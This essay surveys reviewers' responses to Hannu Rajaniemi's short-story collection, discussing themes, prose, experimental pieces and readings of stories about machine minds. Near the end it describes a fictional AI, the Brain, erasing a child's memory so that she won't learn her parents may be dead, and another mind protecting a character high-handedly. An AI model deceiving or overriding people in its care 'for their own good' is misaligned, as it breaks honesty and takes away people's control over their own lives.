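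LibraryThing's most enthusiastic reader calls the dragon "holographic". In a notice that Tachyon Publications reprints, Barnes & Noble counted the story among "computer-dragon romances". The romance ends badly. Geek Chocolate describes two incompatible agencies "mingling and tearing each other apart", and Blue Book Balloon found the story beautiful but sad.

Reviewers don't reveal exactly how the dragon does its damage, but the reader who wrote about companionship says that the server, though it can create universes, has "a very human vulnerability". The most likely reading is that it lets the dragon in because it is lonely, so its power doesn't protect it. A server has to open itself to a visitor to serve it, and this one has no practice because it has never had a visitor. The encounter also changes the server, since the story's first sentence says that it was later "a dragon" itself.

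### "Invisible Planets" and Calvino

In Italo Calvino's *Invisible Cities* (1972), the Venetian traveller Marco Polo tells Kublai Khan about the cities of his empire. He describes fifty-five, all with women's names, in a page or two each. Between the descriptions, the two men discuss whether the cities exist and what they mean. Polo eventually admits that whenever he describes a city, he is saying something about Venice.

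Rajaniemi replaces Polo with a darkship, an intelligent starship that runs on dark matter, and the cities with planets, most of them named after goddesses. The most important change is that the darkship talks to a sub-mind, a part of itself, whereas the Khan is a separate man with an empire of his own to worry about. The darkship is travelling at close to the speed of light and wonders whether its cargo is "worthy of the Network and the Controller", for whom it is evidently collecting what it knows. One LibraryThing reader describes the ship as ancient and fractured, and says it has gathered data for so long that it is no longer sure what is real.

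Geek Chocolate gives the fullest account of the planets. On Lakshmi, which shares its name with the Hindu goddess of wealth, everybody builds rockets and distils fuel in order to mine quantum cryptocurrencies. An ordinary cryptocurrency is digital money that uses a shared record to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A quantum version could instead prevent forgery by relying on the theorem that unknown quantum states can't be copied perfectly, which also protects the treasure in Rajaniemi's novels. A LibraryThing reader noticed a passing reference in the story to a central theorem of quantum physics, probably this one.

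The people of Seshat, a planet named after the Egyptian goddess of writing, write down every word they speak and every thought they have. This extends Bibi's online trail to a whole population and to thoughts. Reading it all would take at least as long as living it did, so most of the record must go unread. The darkship has a similar problem, having collected so much that it can't tell what its collection is worth.

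Value is different on Glaukopis, where the only thing worth trading is an individual's unique vision. The name is Homer's epithet for Athena, usually translated as "bright-eyed" or "grey-eyed". A traveller there would need to have seen things in its own way, and a bigger archive would not help.

According to Blue Book Balloon, the purpose of the descriptions becomes clear only when the ship examines its memories and lets them transform it. The ship has been thinking of the planets as cargo to deliver, but it learns that they have become part of it. Calvino's Polo was really talking about Venice, the home he had left. The darkship has been away so long that the closest thing it has to a home is the journey, and it remakes itself from the planets it describes.

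### Makers, purposes and attachments

Nobody made Bibi's data to be a mind. Somebody did make each of the four minds below, and had a use for it.

| Mind | Who made it | What it is for | What it is attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog | Takeshi, who uplifted him | To be a companion and bring back a childhood memory | Takeshi |
| The son | Takeshi, with a genetic algorithm | To be loved as a son and prove that people own themselves | His own freedom, and to some extent the pets |
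| The server | The Network's builders, who sent its seed by starship | To connect and serve others | The dragon, the first company it has |
| The darkship | Apparently the same builders | To gather knowledge for the Network and the Controller | Its memories of the planets |

The last two entries are based on the assumption that the stories share a Network. The LibraryThing reader who called "Invisible Planets" a "tie-in" to the server's story believed this too.

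Of the four, only the son rejects the role his maker gave him. The dog and the server keep to theirs, and each meets a visitor who appeals to what it was made to want. The son smells so much like Takeshi that the dog almost submits, but the dog wants Takeshi himself and has years of memories to compare the son with. The server wants company of any kind and has never had any, so it has no way of judging the dragon.

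## How reviewers received the collection

Reviewers mostly liked the book, and two of the most prominent praised it lavishly. Amal El-Mohtar reviewed it for NPR in May 2015 in *The Science Of 'Collected Fiction' Is Pure Magic*, where her worst criticism was that "not every story is perfect". The Tolkien scholar Tom Shippey, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, called it the best and most original debut collection in forty years. Daniel Carpenter, however, found it an "ultimately unexceptional and fairly bland read". The blogger Tim Love quoted Carpenter's verdict in November 2025, in brief notes that are among the most recent criticism of the book.

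### Year-end lists and selected praise

The book made year-end lists from NPR and *Locus*, as stated on Tachyon's page for it. The NPR recommendation came from El-Mohtar, whose post *NPR Books Concierge* lists the book among nine that she put forward for the network's guide to 2015. The guide and the review therefore represent one critic's opinion. By then the hardback had sold out, according to *Tachyon tidbits featuring Hannu Rajaniemi, Daryl Gregory, and Susan Palwick*, a post on the publisher's blog.

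Locus (2016) named the book one of twenty-five collections on its *2015 Locus Recommended Reading List*, a consensus of the magazine's editors and reviewers. Two of them, Jonathan Strahan and Gardner Dozois, had already published or reprinted several of the stories. In the same issue, contributors Dozois, Tim Pratt and Cheryl Morgan also made it a personal choice. Strahan's choices, as listed in Tachyon Publications' *Even more year end accolades*, included two other Tachyon books but not this one.

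The publisher, Tachyon, quotes more than twenty favourable reviews on its page for the book but trims some of them, so the page is a poor guide to what reviewers thought. A reviewer at BookLikes expected "some unevenness" in such a mixed book, but added that the best stories were as good as any. Tachyon kept the praise and replaced the remark about unevenness with an ellipsis. Sci-Fi and Fantasy Reviews wrote that the stories range from "perfectly good" to "excellent little gems", and Tachyon quoted only the second phrase. It printed fuller versions of both quotations on its blog. The page includes one sentence each from *Interzone* and Fantasy Literature. The *Interzone* sentence puts Rajaniemi on the cutting edge "in both fact and fiction", which praises his career as much as his stories.

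Some bloggers also had free copies. Blue Book Balloon thanked the publisher for a copy received through NetGalley, which distributes books before publication. Dave Hutchinson presumably had an early copy too, since his review for The Undiscovered Country called the book "forthcoming". This is normal, and professional reviewers don't usually pay for their books either. But bloggers who ask for a particular book generally expect to enjoy it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other readers would respond.

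### Optimism and nightmares

El-Mohtar called most of the book "dexterous, loving, beautifully optimistic work". BH Shepherd, writing for the website LitReactor the same month, said that most of its worlds "sound like absolute nightmares" and that their inhabitants wish they lived elsewhere.

Shepherd and El-Mohtar were judging different things. Shepherd's review follows a set form and mentions the nightmares under the question "Would you want to live there?" El-Mohtar was describing the spirit of the stories, but she also noted what happens in them, summing up the godplague as the "Rapture of the Nerds", a mocking name for the singularity, reimagined as a virulent disease. "Elegy for a Young Elk", for example, is a warm story set in a horrible world.

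Shippey's adjectives were "haunting, unpredictable, curiously uneasy". The full *Wall Street Journal* review requires a subscription, and the passages that Tachyon reprinted don't explain the unease, though the comparison that follows may be a clue. Shippey wrote that, as with William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), you look at the future through the author's eyes "and know yourself outdated". A reader can feel outdated without thinking the future will be bad. Tachyon's own description of the book promises "unpredictable optimism", and its page quotes Shippey's superlatives but leaves out "curiously uneasy".

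Jerome Winter, in the Science Fiction Research Association's *SFRA Review* (2015), made the most detailed case that the stories are optimistic, finding an "underlying utopian conviction" in them despite Rajaniemi's distrust of what companies and governments do with science. Winter's main example is "The Jugaad Cathedral", set in a near-future Edinburgh after a government crackdown on the internet. Kev, a graphic designer, helps a disabled activist develop the algorithm for artificial hands and legs by building a cathedral in an online game. Winter compares this with Foldit, a real game whose players help medical research by folding proteins. In "Skywalker of Earth", a public campaign using open-source technology saves the planet from a scientist who has returned from space to "correct" it.

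People in those two stories share a technology and keep control of it, while Jukka and Esa each gain enormous power and lose control almost at once. A reviewer may therefore find the book more or less hopeful depending partly on which stories they have in mind. The stories about gods and copied minds are mostly darker.

Richard Dansky, a video-game writer, wrote in Green Man Review that the book's real subject was the godlike power that technology already gives people, who can use it to do "wonderful – or terrible – things".

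### Love, loss and loneliness

Iain Maloney reviewed the Gollancz edition in *Invisible Planets by Hannu Rajaniemi*, for the fifth issue of the magazine *Shoreline of Infinity*. Maloney thought the collection held together because "love, loss and loneliness" run through all of it, whether the characters are members of a horrific cult or a dog and a cat. Maloney had feared that the stories wouldn't fit together, because they span more than a decade and the book came out after a trilogy, when a publisher might just want to keep an author's name in view.

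Maloney reads the invented technology as a way to explore personal relationships. "The Jugaad Cathedral" is about friendship, and Kev's mistake is leaving the game to take "real life" more seriously. Recurring names, frequent settings in Finland or Edinburgh, and characters' swearing in Finnish are smaller links between the stories.

Maloney's theme of love, loss and loneliness suits the stories about machine minds and copied people. The server is lonely, the dog has lost his master, and Kosonen has lost his family. But the same theme would unite most collections of short stories. Carpenter saw only "incoherent connections" and complained of having to trudge through stories about "moon magicians, servers and dragons" before reaching "Invisible Planets", which he admired. Geek Chocolate's reviewer, though much more favourable, also found "no clear through line" and wanted an introduction to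 explain where the stories came from. Carpenter also thought that some of the twists felt like last-minute adjustments. One reader had made a similar complaint in 2010 about the escape in "Elegy".

Reviewers disagreed most sharply about the stories based on folklore. Shepherd found "The Oldest Game" and tales like it "impenetrably dull". Gareth D. Jones, who reads only science fiction, wrote in SF Crowsnest in June 2016 that the fantasy was disappointing but not badly done. Winter called "Fisher of Men" a "rich, compelling read", and Alexander Popov, on the blog Random's 23 Cents, admired the Finnish stories' strong sense of place.

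### Difficulty and prose

Halpern had promised that readers would not need to know string theory. Dansky was less reassuring, calling the first story "sink or swim" and saying that a reader is either "along for the ride" or "hopelessly lost". The BookLikes reviewer warned that Rajaniemi's stories have no glossary and that "you're on your own".

Winter's example is "The Server and the Dragon", which mentions "gauge field knots", "Shkadov necklaces" and "supersymmetric vacuums" without explaining any of them. Winter says a quick web search finds plenty of real science behind such terms, but Rajaniemi has chosen to leave it out, so a baffled reader might think he had made them up. Winter found the effect exhilarating at best and "inexplicably confusing and dizzying" at worst. Halpern's promise holds for the plot, if not for every sentence, because a reader can follow the server's loneliness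 without knowing what a gauge field is.

Publishers Weekly, the American book-trade magazine, complained instead in a short notice of the hardback that Rajaniemi sometimes "trips over his own clever prose", particularly when he adds "jarring pop culture references". The notice gives no examples, but Jukka's description of himself as "an evil Bizarro Superman", in the book's first paragraph, may be one. That reference is appropriate, though, because Jukka had wanted to be a comic-book god.

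Publishers Weekly forgave the references because of the "lush language", while Shepherd thought the stories "sparse with prose". Both descriptions are understandable, because Rajaniemi uses vivid and unusual words but not many of them, and he leaves out explanations that would make the stories longer but easier to read. Sci-Fi and Fantasy Reviews noticed "the odd awkward construction" but was one of the few to say the prose was easy to read.

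### "Snow White Is Dead" and the Twitter stories

"Snow White Is Dead" is the only story in the book that Rajaniemi wrote for a program to rearrange. He made it with Sam Halliday, his partner in ThinkTank Maths, in 2012, according to CreativeMornings' *Would You Let An AI Read Your Mind?* The reader wore a headset that measured the brain's electrical activity. The program estimated from this whether the reader responded more to images of life or of death, and chose the next part of the story accordingly. Volunteers tried it at the Edinburgh International Science Festival. In ISPR's *Neurofiction* (2016), reposted from *Wired*, Rajaniemi likened it to a Choose Your Own Adventure book "but without conscious choice". He thought people enjoyed feeling in control, "even if it's to some extent an illusion". He wanted to find out which passages produce a sense of wonder and write more of them, but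 that would have needed a hospital-grade scanner. The book prints the most popular route through the story and gives a web address for the program.

Rajaniemi told New Media Scotland, in *About_Unused Tomorrows and Other Stories*, that he wanted to learn from his Twitter stories how much "futureshock and sense of wonder" would fit into 140 characters. In one of them, a military experiment produces intelligent snow, which defeats the world's armies and puts a snowman on the throne. The story leaves the reader to imagine the war itself. Winter thought the Twitter stories hardly differ from Rajaniemi's usual style, which is already very compressed.

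Maloney would have left out both experiments, "Snow White" and the twenty-four Twitter stories. Maloney thought "Skywalker of Earth", the longest story, made a natural ending, and that the pieces after it "feel like DVD extras". Maloney called the averaged-out version of "Snow White" "flat and disjointed". According to its introduction, nobody is supposed to read it this way. The Twitter stories fill three pages, and Maloney found that they blur together when read from top to bottom.

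In this part of the book, El-Mohtar found the experiment and Rajaniemi's introductions "utterly fascinating". She did not say whether the printed "Snow White" works as a story, so she and Maloney disagree less than they seem to. Geek Chocolate called the story "enjoyable and relevant" even without the electrodes. Love, who had trouble engaging with several of the other stories, also liked it.

Maloney is more persuasive about the Twitter stories. Rajaniemi posted them daily, so his followers had time to think about each one before the next, and a printed list removes that pause. The case against "Snow White" is weaker. A reader with a headset would also have seen only one route through it, and the printed route is one that the program could produce. Readers of the book miss the experience of having a machine choose the route, but the story may still be good.

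### What reviewers wrote about AI and uploads

Reviewers wrote far more about style and feeling than about AI or uploads. Maloney does not mention AI. Neither does Publishers Weekly, which says only that in some stories about machines the "characters still feel real". Their accounts of "His Master's Voice" leave out the subject, even though the story's plot depends on a law against copying people and a company's claim to own a man's mind.

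| Reviewer | How the review describes "His Master's Voice" |
|---|---|
| El-Mohtar | A magnificent homage to the HMV logo |
| Shepherd | Two uplifted pets try to resurrect their master with music |
| Dansky | A shaggy dog story with "household pets who DJ" |
| Maloney | A revenge plot by a cat and a dog |
| Winter | A fresh treatment of the "often tired trope" of AI |
| Geek Chocolate | A rescue complicated by clones and digital rights management |

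Only Geek Chocolate mentions the legal problem, and none of the six reviewers asks whether the mind the pets recover is really their master's. Geek Chocolate comes closer to questions of identity when discussing the godplague, which it says left its victims "who they are but added something else, something alien". That is debatable, since the cure erased many of Jukka's memories.

Winter discusses AI more fully than the other reviewers, and traces some of the book's "most resonant meditations" to Rajaniemi's interest in AI research. But Winter reads "Deus Ex Homine" as a story about soldiers home from Iraq and Afghanistan and the harm high-tech war does to people. This reading fits Aileen, a soldier on leave, but doesn't explain why the enemy is an AI that grants wishes. Winter also calls the infected babies "artificially intelligent", though they are human.

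In "Tyche and the Ants", a child named Tyche lives alone on the Moon in the care of an AI called the Brain. Winter explains that the Brain makes her undergo treatments that erase her memory so that she won't know her parents may be dead. Winter reads the story as a warning against blind faith in big science, while Jones thought the parents' fate mattered less than Tyche's adventures. Neither reviewer asks whether a machine that looks after a child should be allowed to deceive her for her own good, although the story clearly raises the question and the Fish protects Jukka in a similarly high-handed way.

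Hutchinson took the ideas about the singularity more seriously, treating them as a kind of religion. Hutchinson argued that people who pride themselves on being rational have made new gods out of exponential progress and "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet. This helps explain why Rajaniemi can put Finnish deities and runaway AIs in the same book. But it is a judgement on the people who believe in the singularity, and doesn't settle whether they are right.

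Lack of space explains some of this. A reviewer covering twenty pieces has a sentence or two for each, whereas the readers who argued about "Elegy" in 2010 had a whole discussion for one story. But Love, who was free to choose any passage in 2025, quoted Jukka's boast about building "my own Friendly AI slave" without comment.
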